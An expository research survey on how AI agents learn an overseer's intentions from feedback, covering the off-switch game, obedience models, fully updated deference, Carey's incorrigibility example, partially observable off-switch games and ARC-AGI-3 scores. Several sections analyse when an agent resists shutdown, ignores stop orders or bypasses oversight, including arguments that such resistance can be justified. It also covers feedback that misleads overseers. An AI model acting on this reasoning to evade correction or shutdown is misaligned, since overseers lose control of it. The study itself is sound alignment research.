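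Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) proved in *Reward Compatibility* that, without further assumptions, no method can efficiently learn even the set in tasks with very many states. They instead measure how far the overseer's behaviour falls short of the best possible under a proposed reward. An agent can estimate this in some large tasks, but both intentions in the server example would get a perfect score.

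### Intentions that rarely differ

Comparisons can separate intentions that demonstrations can't, but they do so slowly when the intentions rarely disagree. Suppose an overseer wants either candid answers or flattering ones, and the two intentions call for different answers on only a fraction α = 0.01 of prompts. On those prompts, the overseer picks the answer they want with probability ½ + b, where b = 0.1. On all other prompts, the overseer's choices are the same under both intentions.

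On a prompt that matters, the candid answer wins 60% of the time under one intention and 40% under the other. By the same majority-vote calculation as for other comparisons, the assistant needs ln(1/δ)/(2b²) answers, which is 150 for δ = 5%. (An exact calculation gives about 65.) Only one prompt in 100 matters, so the assistant has to sift through about

ln(1/δ)/(2αb²)

prompts to find them, or 15,000.

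*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), a single-author working paper, uses the two-world argument to give a lower bound for this problem. Each answer on a prompt that matters provides 2b · ln((1 + 2b)/(1 − 2b)) of evidence, which is close to 8b², or 0.081 here. Averaged over all prompts, that is 0.00081 per round. The chance of naming the wrong intention after n rounds is then at least ¼ · exp(−0.00081n), so reducing it to 5% takes at least about 2,000 rounds. The stricter threshold of 2.65 from the bandit bounds raises this to about 3,300.

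Gaikwad states the bound in queries but proves it for rounds. In each round, a random prompt arrives and the assistant decides whether to ask about it. An assistant that recognises the prompts that matter can skip the rest, so it would make only about 20 queries in 2,000 rounds.

The theorem doesn't support Gaikwad's claim in the abstract that the number of samples needed is exponential. The error can fall exponentially as rounds accumulate, and the number of rounds needed grows only as 1/(αb²) times log(1/δ).

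Recognising the right prompts is easy for an assistant that has both intentions in mind, because they are the prompts on which the two intentions call for different answers. An assistant that can't recognise them has to pool all its answers. If the other prompts split evenly, the candid answer wins 50.1% of the time under one intention and 49.9% under the other. The assistant then needs ln(1/δ)/(2α²b²) answers, a hundred times as many as the prompts it would otherwise have to sift. For α = 0.01 and δ = 5%, the numbers are:

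| Lean toward the truth (b) | Answers, if it recognises the prompts | Prompts to sift | Answers, if it can't recognise them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 15,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.05 | 600 | 60,000 | 6 million |
| 0.01 | 15,000 | 1.5 million | 150 million |
| 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough | no number is enough |

### Answers that carry no information

When b is zero, each of the overseer's choices is as likely under one intention as under the other, so the assistant will remain as uncertain between them as it was at the start, however many answers it receives. Its reason to defer to the overseer on those prompts may therefore never go away.

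Feedback can fail to separate two intentions when the overseer doesn't see everything the agent does. Suppose the overseer of a coding assistant sees the finished program but not the files the assistant deleted along the way. Choices between finished programs can't show how much the overseer would mind the deletions. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed agents that know what their overseer can see and take it into account. In some cases the feedback determines the reward up to a constant, but in other realistic cases no amount of feedback removes the ambiguity.

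An overseer's answers can also lean strongly one way without showing which intention the overseer has. Suppose an overseer who wants candour picks the candid answer 60% of the time, while an overseer who wants flattery is easily confused and picks the flattering answer only 40% of the time. Both pick the candid answer 60% of the time, so an agent can't tell them apart by their answers. Gaikwad's formal definition, taken literally, describes this case, because the answers lean toward the overseer's true intention when it is candour and away from it when it is flattery. The figure of 2,000 rounds holds only if the answers lean toward the true intention in both cases.

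An assistant that wrongly assumes the answers are right more often than wrong will become confident anyway. If the overseer is the confused one, then after 150 answers the assistant has at least a 95% chance of settling on the wrong intention.

### Overseers as a limited channel

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives an error floor that more data can't remove even when every answer is informative. Cao, an independent researcher, models the overseer as a communication channel. What the overseer wants shapes an internal judgement, and the judgement shapes the feedback. Each stage loses information, so the feedback carries at most some amount C about what the overseer wants. If there are M equally likely wishes and each calls for a different action, the agent's chance of choosing the wrong one is at least

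1 − (C + ln 2)/ln M.

With 1,000 possible wishes and one yes-or-no answer, C is at most ln 2 and the floor is 80%. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula.

The floor depends on Cao's assumption that every decision concerns a freshly drawn wish and that the agent gets one piece of feedback about it. Earlier examples concern other wishes, so the agent can learn from them how to interpret feedback, but they add no evidence about the present wish. This is a reasonable model of an assistant that gets one short instruction from each new user.

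The floor changes when an overseer with one lasting intention answers many questions. If the answers are independent given that intention, m of them can carry up to m·C of information, and the floor becomes 1 − (m·C + ln 2)/ln M. For 1,000 possible intentions and error-free yes-or-no answers, the floor reaches zero at nine answers, and ten well-chosen questions are enough to identify the intention. If each answer is right only 60% of the time, C falls to about 0.02 and the floor stays above zero for about 310 answers. Limited capacity then slows learning but doesn't stop it, unless the answers carry no information about the distinction that matters.

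Cao's calculation also assumes that the context gives no hint about which of the M wishes is right. In practice, a user's request usually rules out most of them. Cao doesn't measure the capacity of any real overseer, and notes that anyone applying the bound would have to specify the channel and check that different wishes call for different actions.

### What breaks the deadlock

An agent can sometimes separate two intentions by asking a different question. In the server example, the overseer could settle the matter by answering "cloud or laptop?" once. A demonstration by an optimal overseer shows only the best option, whereas a comparison can include worse ones. The coding assistant could show its overseer the list of deleted files. If the assistant can write its own test prompts, it can ask 150 questions about candour and flattery without waiting for 15,000 prompts to arrive.

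An agent can separate intentions without asking questions, by watching the overseer in new situations. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that can design the tasks in which it watches the overseer. In every state, the overseer can either stay or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, and the overseer's choice shows whether the hidden reward is above or below a known value. Each task halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven tasks determine all the rewards to within 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, however many states there are.

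Few agents have that much control over their surroundings. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a weaker version in which the agent could only place walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With behaviour from only one maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and selection rule misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. More mazes help because they change the overseer's options. If the overseer goes to square y, four steps away, instead of square x, eleven steps away, then with a discount factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least 21% as much as x.

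When the agent can't choose its tasks, it may never identify the reward, but it can still limit its mistakes. Amin, Jiang and Singh let an adversary choose the tasks, and the overseer gives a demonstration only when the agent makes a mistake, meaning that its plan is more than ε worse than the best. The agent keeps a region of possible rewards and plans with the reward at its centre. Each demonstration rules out at least half of the region, and the agent encloses the rest in a new, slightly smaller ellipsoid. With d unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most of order d² · ln(d/ε), or about 2,400 for d = 20 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough, because the agent can keep copying it. Like other mistake bounds, this one doesn't limit when mistakes happen, so the first may come after years of identical tasks.

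*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that when an overseer sometimes makes mistakes, the overseer's behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if it is observed in two sufficiently different environments, or in one environment under two different discount factors. An agent may not need to know the reward that precisely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that what an agent learns can carry over to new environments even if the reward is still partly ambiguous, provided that the environments it has seen differ enough.

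If the overseer's answers are misleading, the agent needs outside knowledge of where and how. If it knows that the answers on certain prompts lean away from the truth by 0.1, it can reverse them and learn as much as it would from answers that lean toward the truth by 0.1. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a more general version of this idea. Suppose a robot hand moves in front of a ball, and the evaluator approves because the hand seems to have grasped it. If the agent knows what the evaluator believed, it can treat the approval as evidence that grasping the ball is good, not that hiding it is.

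This knowledge can't come from the misleading answers alone, because an overseer who wants candour and a confused one who wants flattery give the same answers. It could come from a slower, more careful review of a few cases. A single review that is right 95% of the time is as reliable as about 65 answers that are each right 60% of the time.

The reviewer still has to know which cases to check. If a detector finds only half of the prompts that matter, the assistant has to sift through 30,000 prompts instead of 15,000. If it finds all of them but also flags 1% of the ordinary prompts, half of the flagged prompts provide no information, and the average lean falls to 0.05. The assistant then needs 600 answers instead of 150, and again has to sift through about 30,000 prompts to get them.

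## An overseer who gives orders and can switch the agent off

An overseer can also give feedback by ordering an agent to do something or by switching it off. If the overseer stops an action, that is evidence that the action would have done harm. But an agent may be able to ignore an order or disable its off switch, so it matters whether the agent has a reason to defer and how long that reason lasts.

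### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this as a single decision. The agent has one possible action, whose value to the overseer is U. The overseer knows U, but the agent doesn't. The agent wants the best outcome for the overseer and has three options:

- act without asking, for example by disabling the off switch, which is worth U
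- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the overseer can either allow it or switch the agent off.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example by Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its overseer. It thinks the booking's value to the overseer, U, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that the overseer approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that the overseer refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

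In general, an overseer who never errs allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). An agent that doesn't wait either acts or switches itself off, whichever is better on average. The gain from waiting is therefore

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the agent's beliefs. The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, whatever U turns out to be. When the agent expects the action to do good, the gain equals the chance that the action is harmful times the average harm if it is. For the hotel, this is 40% × 20 = 8, which is the difference between 18 and 10.

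Waiting helps only because the overseer's decision depends on U. Suppose instead that lightning might switch the agent off, and that it is equally likely to strike whether the action is good or bad. Waiting to see if it strikes is never better than choosing at once between acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the agent will defer only if it is uncertain about what the overseer wants and believes that the overseer's decisions reflect those wants.

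### How the gain shrinks as the agent learns

Suppose the assistant gets to know its overseer better and now thinks U is between −10 and 90, which makes it 90% sure that the overseer would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is still slightly better, but the gain from asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

On average, learning can only reduce the agent's gain from waiting for the overseer. An overseer who never errs makes the right decision whatever the agent has learned, so the expected value of waiting stays the same while the agent gets better at deciding alone. A particular piece of news can still raise the gain, for example, when an assistant that was confident about a plan hears a complaint about a similar one.

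The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. The agent's initial belief about U is a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The true value is 0.5. The agent learns from observations, such as the overseer's remarks about similar plans, and each one equals the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. If the observations average exactly 0.5, then after n of them the agent's belief has

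average m = 0.5n/(n + 4) and standard deviation s = 2/√(n + 4).

The gain from waiting is then s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function.

| Observations | Average belief about U | Standard deviation | Gain from waiting | Highest error rate at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 29% |
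| 16 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 9% |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.002 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |

The gain never reaches zero, so the agent always waits if asking is free and the overseer never errs. But suppose each question takes up overseer time worth 0.01. The gain falls below 0.01 after 38 observations. The agent still assigns a 7% chance to the action being harmful, but the average harm in that case would be only about 0.14, so the question isn't worth asking. If the overseer's time were worth only 0.001 per question, the agent would still stop asking after about 83 observations.

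The agent defers for much longer when the true value is close to zero. At a cost of 0.01, it stops deferring after about 350 observations if the true value is 0.1, and after about 6,400 if the true value is 0. The agent needs the most feedback when a mistake matters least, as it does in a bandit problem when two options are nearly equal in value.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that if asking has a downside, an agent that is certain what the overseer wants never defers, even to a perfectly rational overseer. If the agent is right, asking would only waste the overseer's time.

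### Overseers who make mistakes

Deference can also end when asking is free, if the overseer sometimes makes mistakes. The more the assistant has learned about its overseer, the fewer mistakes it tolerates. Neth returns to the assistant that thinks U is between −10 and 90, and supposes that the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than the 40 the assistant expects from acting without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. With a range of −40 to 60, the assistant would keep asking until the error rate reached 31%.

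*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that five numbers determine the agent's choice, whatever the agent believes and whatever mistakes the overseer makes. They are the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the overseer decides correctly in each case. An agent that expects the action to do good should wait only if the harm it expects the overseer to prevent is at least as large as the benefit it expects the overseer to block by mistake. The last column of the table applies this rule to an overseer who errs equally often in both cases.

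People are more likely to make mistakes about close calls. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also considered an overseer who allows the action with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry formula. For normally distributed beliefs, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved that the agent gains from waiting only while

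|m| < s²/(2β).

If the condition for waiting doesn't hold, the agent acts without asking when m is positive and switches itself off when m is negative. In the illustration, that condition is n < 4/β. With β = 0.1, the overseer would wrongly stop an action worth 0.5 only 0.7% of the time, yet after 40 observations the agent has no reason to wait, even if asking carries no penalty.

Sometimes the agent is right to act without waiting for the overseer's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

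But the agent bases these calculations on its own beliefs, so it also stops waiting when it wrongly thinks it knows enough. Suppose it has heard 16 remarks four times each and counts them as 64 separate observations. It calculates that asking a question would gain it 0.002, when the correct figure is 0.045. If the penalty for asking is 0.01, it won't ask, even though asking would be worthwhile.

In 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues had agents learn an overseer's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons and then decide whether to defer. The agents that estimated their uncertainty sometimes deferred. An agent that kept only its single best estimate, with no record of its uncertainty, never did. It had seen the same data as the others, so its confidence came from its design. Benavoli and colleagues treat keeping only the best estimate as equivalent to using an ordinary neural network.

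Designers can't solve the problem just by making the agent very unsure of itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Obedience over many rounds

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied an agent that receives a new order in every round and decides whether to follow it. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, as in the reward models that learn from comparisons. The overseer knows the weights, and the agent has to infer them from the orders. The rounds are independent, so the agent's actions don't affect later choices.

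The overseer orders each action with probability proportional to exp(value/β), so it is more likely to order good actions but sometimes makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible agent always obeys if and only if the overseer is perfectly rational. If the overseer never makes mistakes, any weights that fit all the orders so far must rank the latest ordered action first, so the agent has no reason to do anything else. An agent with a fallible overseer eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise bad orders and choose better actions.

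They simulated this with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, drawing the weights and features at random. In each round, the agent estimated the weights that made the orders so far most likely, and took the best action under those weights. It earned more than an agent that always obeyed, and its advantage grew toward the maximum possible. Meanwhile, it obeyed less often, until it followed only orders to take the best action. By a rough calculation, those make up about half of all orders with these settings.

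When the overseer was less rational, the agent could gain more from disobedience in the long run, but this took longer because each order provided less evidence. Doubling β halves the effect of any difference in value on the overseer's choice. When the options are close in value, the 1/Δ² law then implies that the agent needs about four times as many orders.

In this simulation, obedience fell because the agent had learned what the overseer wanted, and the overseer benefited. But when the agent's list of features was missing some, it obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than an agent that always obeyed. Agents with superfluous features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, but still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

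An agent that is missing a feature can't make sense of orders that depend on that feature, so it treats them as mistakes. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights are, one of the outer actions is at least as good as the middle one, so the agent never follows an order to take the middle one. If the middle action were "do nothing", the agent would ignore every order to stop, even if the overseer had a good reason that the agent's two features couldn't express.

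Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The agent obeys every order for an initial period (ten rounds in their simulation). For each of those orders, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence. An agent with a good list of features would have obeyed nearly every time. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is too low, the agent concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulation, this improved the results of agents with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others in the long run.

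### Fully updated deference

In these models, the agent must either act now or let the overseer decide. A real agent might also be able to avoid the switch, find out what the overseer wants, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In their game, the agent can learn about U only from the overseer's use of the switch.

An agent that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned all it can, and it may resist earlier if it can foresee that it will learn more. This objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research programme of CHAI, Russell's group at Berkeley.

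Suppose an agent thinks its overseer has one of three wishes, each equally likely. Fulfilling the right wish is worth 10 and fulfilling a wrong one is worth 0, so acting on a guess is worth 3.3 on average. If the overseer switches the agent off, the overseer will pursue the right wish alone, less effectively, which is worth 6. Given only these two options, the agent prefers to be switched off. But suppose it could prevent the overseer from switching it off, watch the overseer until it knew the wish, and then fulfil it. If watching reduces the value by 1, this plan is worth 9, so the agent has a reason to resist being switched off.

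The agent can start resisting shutdown long before it learns which wish is the right one. It still has no idea at that point, and only needs to expect that it will find out.

Making the overseer's wish harder to learn doesn't give the agent much more reason to wait for the overseer's decisions. If the overseer's behaviour depends on the wish, the agent can learn the wish by watching. If the overseer would do much the same under all three wishes, the agent can probably do the same thing better. If no feedback can separate the remaining wishes, as in some cases of reward ambiguity, the agent will choose whatever is best on average across them and from then on behave as if it had a fixed goal. Permanent uncertainty gives the agent a reason to wait only if the overseer's decisions reflect something it can't learn in any other way.

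Defenders of the approach reply that the agent may be right to resist. If the true wish is one of the three and the agent's figures are correct, switching the agent off would be a mistake, because the overseer would get 6 instead of 9 by the overseer's own standards. If the figures are wrong, the agent has a false belief, and a more capable agent should have fewer false beliefs. On this view, the danger comes from leaving the true wish off the agent's list, or from developers improving an agent's ability to act faster than its ability to judge evidence.

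The off-switch game partly supports this reply. Suppose the agent proposes to keep running, learn the wish and then fulfil it. An overseer who never errs and understands the plan will approve it whenever it is better than shutdown, so the agent loses nothing by asking if asking has no drawbacks. Expecting to learn more gives the agent a reason to resist only if asking has drawbacks or the overseer might wrongly refuse, and both conditions are realistic.

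The reply is much weaker if the overseer's true wish isn't on the agent's list. Suppose the overseer has a fourth wish, and fulfilling any of the three listed is worth nothing. The agent watches, settles on the listed wish that fits best, and expects a value of 9 but delivers 0. When the overseer reaches for the switch, the agent can explain this only as a mistake by the overseer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives a comic example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure about the colour but not about whether to make paperclips.

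An off switch is supposed to protect people in this situation. The agent's uncertainty about the overseer's wishes provides that protection only if the agent would learn those wishes correctly given unlimited evidence. Guaranteeing this would solve most of the original problem, and many researchers turned to off switches because they doubted they could guarantee it.

The approach may still be useful while the agent knows little about people, because it then has good reasons to ask. Researchers could use that time to improve its model of human preferences. But they can't count on the agent cooperating for as long as it is uncertain, because an agent that plans ahead may resist sooner.

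Other researchers look for reasons to defer that don't depend on the agent's uncertainty about what the overseer wants. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the agent learns from its rewards when to ask and when to act alone. However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function makes an agent satisfy all five of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction in every environment where it can switch itself off or tamper with its own rewards.

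### An error in the agent's model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer gets the reward function wrong. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the overseer, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The agent doesn't know which value is correct, so it has a good reason to follow an order to take the safe action.

With 10% probability, however, the reward function has a sign error, and the agent believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain, but both values are higher than the 1 for the safe action and the 0 for shutting down. It therefore gains nothing by waiting and takes the risky action whatever the overseer orders. In half of these cases the overseer loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases. That is more than the overseer can gain in all the other cases combined.

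More feedback doesn't help, because orders can change the agent's belief about which value is correct but can't reveal the sign error. The agent remains somewhat uncertain throughout, yet misplaced confidence still leads it to stop deferring. Whether it defers depends on whether it thinks acting could be worse than stopping.

Carey then considered an agent with a hard-wired command to shut down. The overseer can order the safe action first, then switch the agent off if it disobeys. This earns 1 with a correct reward function and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty agent can avoid situations where the overseer can switch it off, it does so, and the large losses return. If the agent instead gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when its reward function is correct, and never does anything useful.

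Carey also found a case where the test proposed by Milli and colleagues fails. Suppose the agent's model treats two different actions as the same, and the agent always carries out the worse one. While it watches the overseer repeatedly choose the better action, it predicts every choice correctly and passes the test. It then carries out the worse action indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the agent permanently ignores orders to shut down.

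The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a disagreement about whether an agent should ever ignore a shutdown command because the overseer is probably mistaken. Milli and colleagues consider this behavior desirable, while Carey considers it a flaw. Their results are compatible, since Milli and colleagues prove that disobedience helps when the agent's model is right, and Carey shows how much harm it can do when the model is wrong. Carey argues that a shutdown command is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it should depend only on a small module that people can verify. The agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid that module.

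### Agents that don't value learning

An agent can also fail to defer because it doesn't want the information. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent's decisions worse on average, and the off-switch result rests on the same reasoning. Neth points out that Good's theorem requires an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability.

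Designers might have good reasons to build agents that don't meet these conditions. They might want an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or to use ranges of probabilities when it has too little data for exact ones. Either kind of agent sometimes prefers not to learn. The first kind, for example, may avoid asking a question because the answer could mislead it.

The second condition is difficult for any real agent to meet, because exact updating takes too much computation in general. An agent may also know that its updating could go wrong, and Neth notes that even a small chance of this can sometimes make it rational to refuse free information. In all of these cases, the agent can be completely uncertain about what the overseer wants and still not ask.

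Even an agent that does value learning may not defer to its overseer. The assistant in the earlier example is 90% sure its overseer would like the hotel. If the overseer's answer is wrong 2% of the time, doing whatever the overseer says is worth about 39.7, slightly less than booking without asking. If the assistant asks and the overseer says no, Bayes' theorem gives a 16% chance that the overseer would still like the hotel. A good booking gains so much more than a bad one loses that booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, so the assistant books the hotel anyway.

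If the agent's initial beliefs were accurate, ignoring the answer would benefit the overseer by about 0.3 on average. But Neth argues that designers may find it as hard to give an agent the right initial beliefs as to give it the right reward function. The off-switch game was meant to make deference safe without either, but it fails to once the agent allows for mistakes by the overseer. The error could also be permanent. In an example from Russell that Neth mentions, an agent might carry out a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky orange forever, without asking first, because it is confident that people would approve.

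### When the agent sees what the overseer can't

So far, the overseer has known the value of the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers an agent and an overseer who each see only part of the situation. It shows that the agent may have a reason not to wait even if the overseer is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

In their example, an assistant has a piece of code that will delete some files for its overseer. The overseer's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the overseer knows the version, and only the assistant knows the type of code. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

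| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the overseer learns nothing about the code from the question. The overseer should then refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Following this policy is worth 1 on average.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the overseer again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four outcomes are now 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 1.75. This is the best average the assistant and overseer can achieve, so an assistant that wants the best result for its overseer will sometimes use its relevant knowledge to bypass the off switch. It still makes a small mistake when it runs legacy code on version 2.0.

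Garber and colleagues proved that the agent can always defer to the overseer without loss if the overseer's information already includes everything relevant that the agent has seen. If the agent's information includes everything relevant that the overseer has seen, the agent never needs to defer. Between these extremes, no simple rule applies, and giving the overseer more information, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less often.

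Agents will probably often know about possible failures that their supervisors can't see. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that has inspected its workspace and a software agent that has read a codebase. When such an agent acts without asking, its supervisor can't easily tell whether it has checked for those failures or wrongly assumes there are none.

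The simplest remedy is for the agent to report what it has seen. If the assistant tells the overseer which type of code it has, the overseer can allow the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones. The average rises to 2, and the assistant can always wait. But this works reliably only if the agent can report everything relevant. Garber and colleagues proved that when the agent and overseer can exchange only limited messages, the best agent sometimes defers less than it would with no communication.

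## Frontier models in unfamiliar games

Many of the theorems have constants too large for predicting how much feedback a real system will need. A more direct approach is to put current AI models in an unfamiliar environment and count the actions they take before they succeed. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games released in March 2026, was built for this kind of test.

### Games without instructions

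*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. A model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

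Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. A player can complete the first level by luck. In a game called ls20, a random player does so once in 355 tries. To rule out luck on later levels, the Foundation ran a random player for a million steps and required that it never complete any level after the first.

### Scoring against people

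If the baseline player completes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)².

A model that completes a level in twice as many actions as the baseline player scores 25% on that level, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. On the official leaderboard, a model has to stop once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a completed level scores at least 4%. Reasoning and calls to other software don't count as actions. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game the first level counts for a fifteenth of the score and the last for a third.

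The baseline comes from about ten members of the public, who each play the game once without having seen it before. For each level, the Foundation uses the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If there are two middle values, it uses the higher.

The Foundation changed these rules in April 2026. The baseline had been the second-best player's performance, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level where an early choice could lock a player out of the shortest route. Players who happened to choose well then set a target that equally capable players couldn't reach. The Foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on some levels can make up for a poor score on another. Together, the changes added about half a percentage point to scores, far too little to explain the rise later in the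 year.

A model no longer has to match the baseline on every level to get a perfect total, because the maximum score per level is higher. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a model that scores 115% on each of the first four levels of a five-level game can take about 20% more actions than the baseline player on the fifth and still score 100% overall.

The baseline is also more demanding than "human level" suggests. The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. The Foundation accepts a game if at least two people finish it. In its data for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Only two of the 12 people who tried a game called sp80 finished it, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of their two results. A model that matches the baseline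 does as well as a typical successful player, and better than a typical player.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In a game with five levels, a model that matched the baseline on the first level and completed no others would earn 6.7% for that game. A model would average 0.5% across all the games if it did this in one game out of 13 and completed no levels in the rest.

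ARC Prize now reports results on two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses older material when the record gets long.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
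| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard scores for the last three models, from results the Foundation released on December 4. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the setup. That score presumably comes from the adapter, because it is so far above the model's standard score. *Results* lists some other recent models much lower, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% and Grok 4.7 at 10.1%.

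TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different setups. (A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions.) On the standard setup, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months.

The setup affects the score so much because an agent can learn only from the observations it still has. The bounds in earlier sections assume the agent remembers everything it has seen. A model that doesn't write down what a key did has to press it again or guess. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the standard setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the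 same effect in July. In one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

### How few actions Astra needed

In a run with the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The action counts are small. In a game called vc33, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth.

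These action counts include both learning the rules and carrying out a plan. If a level takes 30 moves to complete, a player who already knows everything about it still uses 30 actions. Some of Astra's advantage may therefore come from finding shorter routes, not from learning faster. The action count is an upper limit on the feedback Astra needed, and the true amount may be much lower.

ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people even after it could complete the games. Methods that try everything still do, but once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

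Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set, while the Foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted. An agent can use extra computation to learn more from each observation, but neither the score nor the bounds on feedback account for that computation.

### Why a few dozen actions can be enough

The games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. A single observation can therefore rule out a hypothesis for good.

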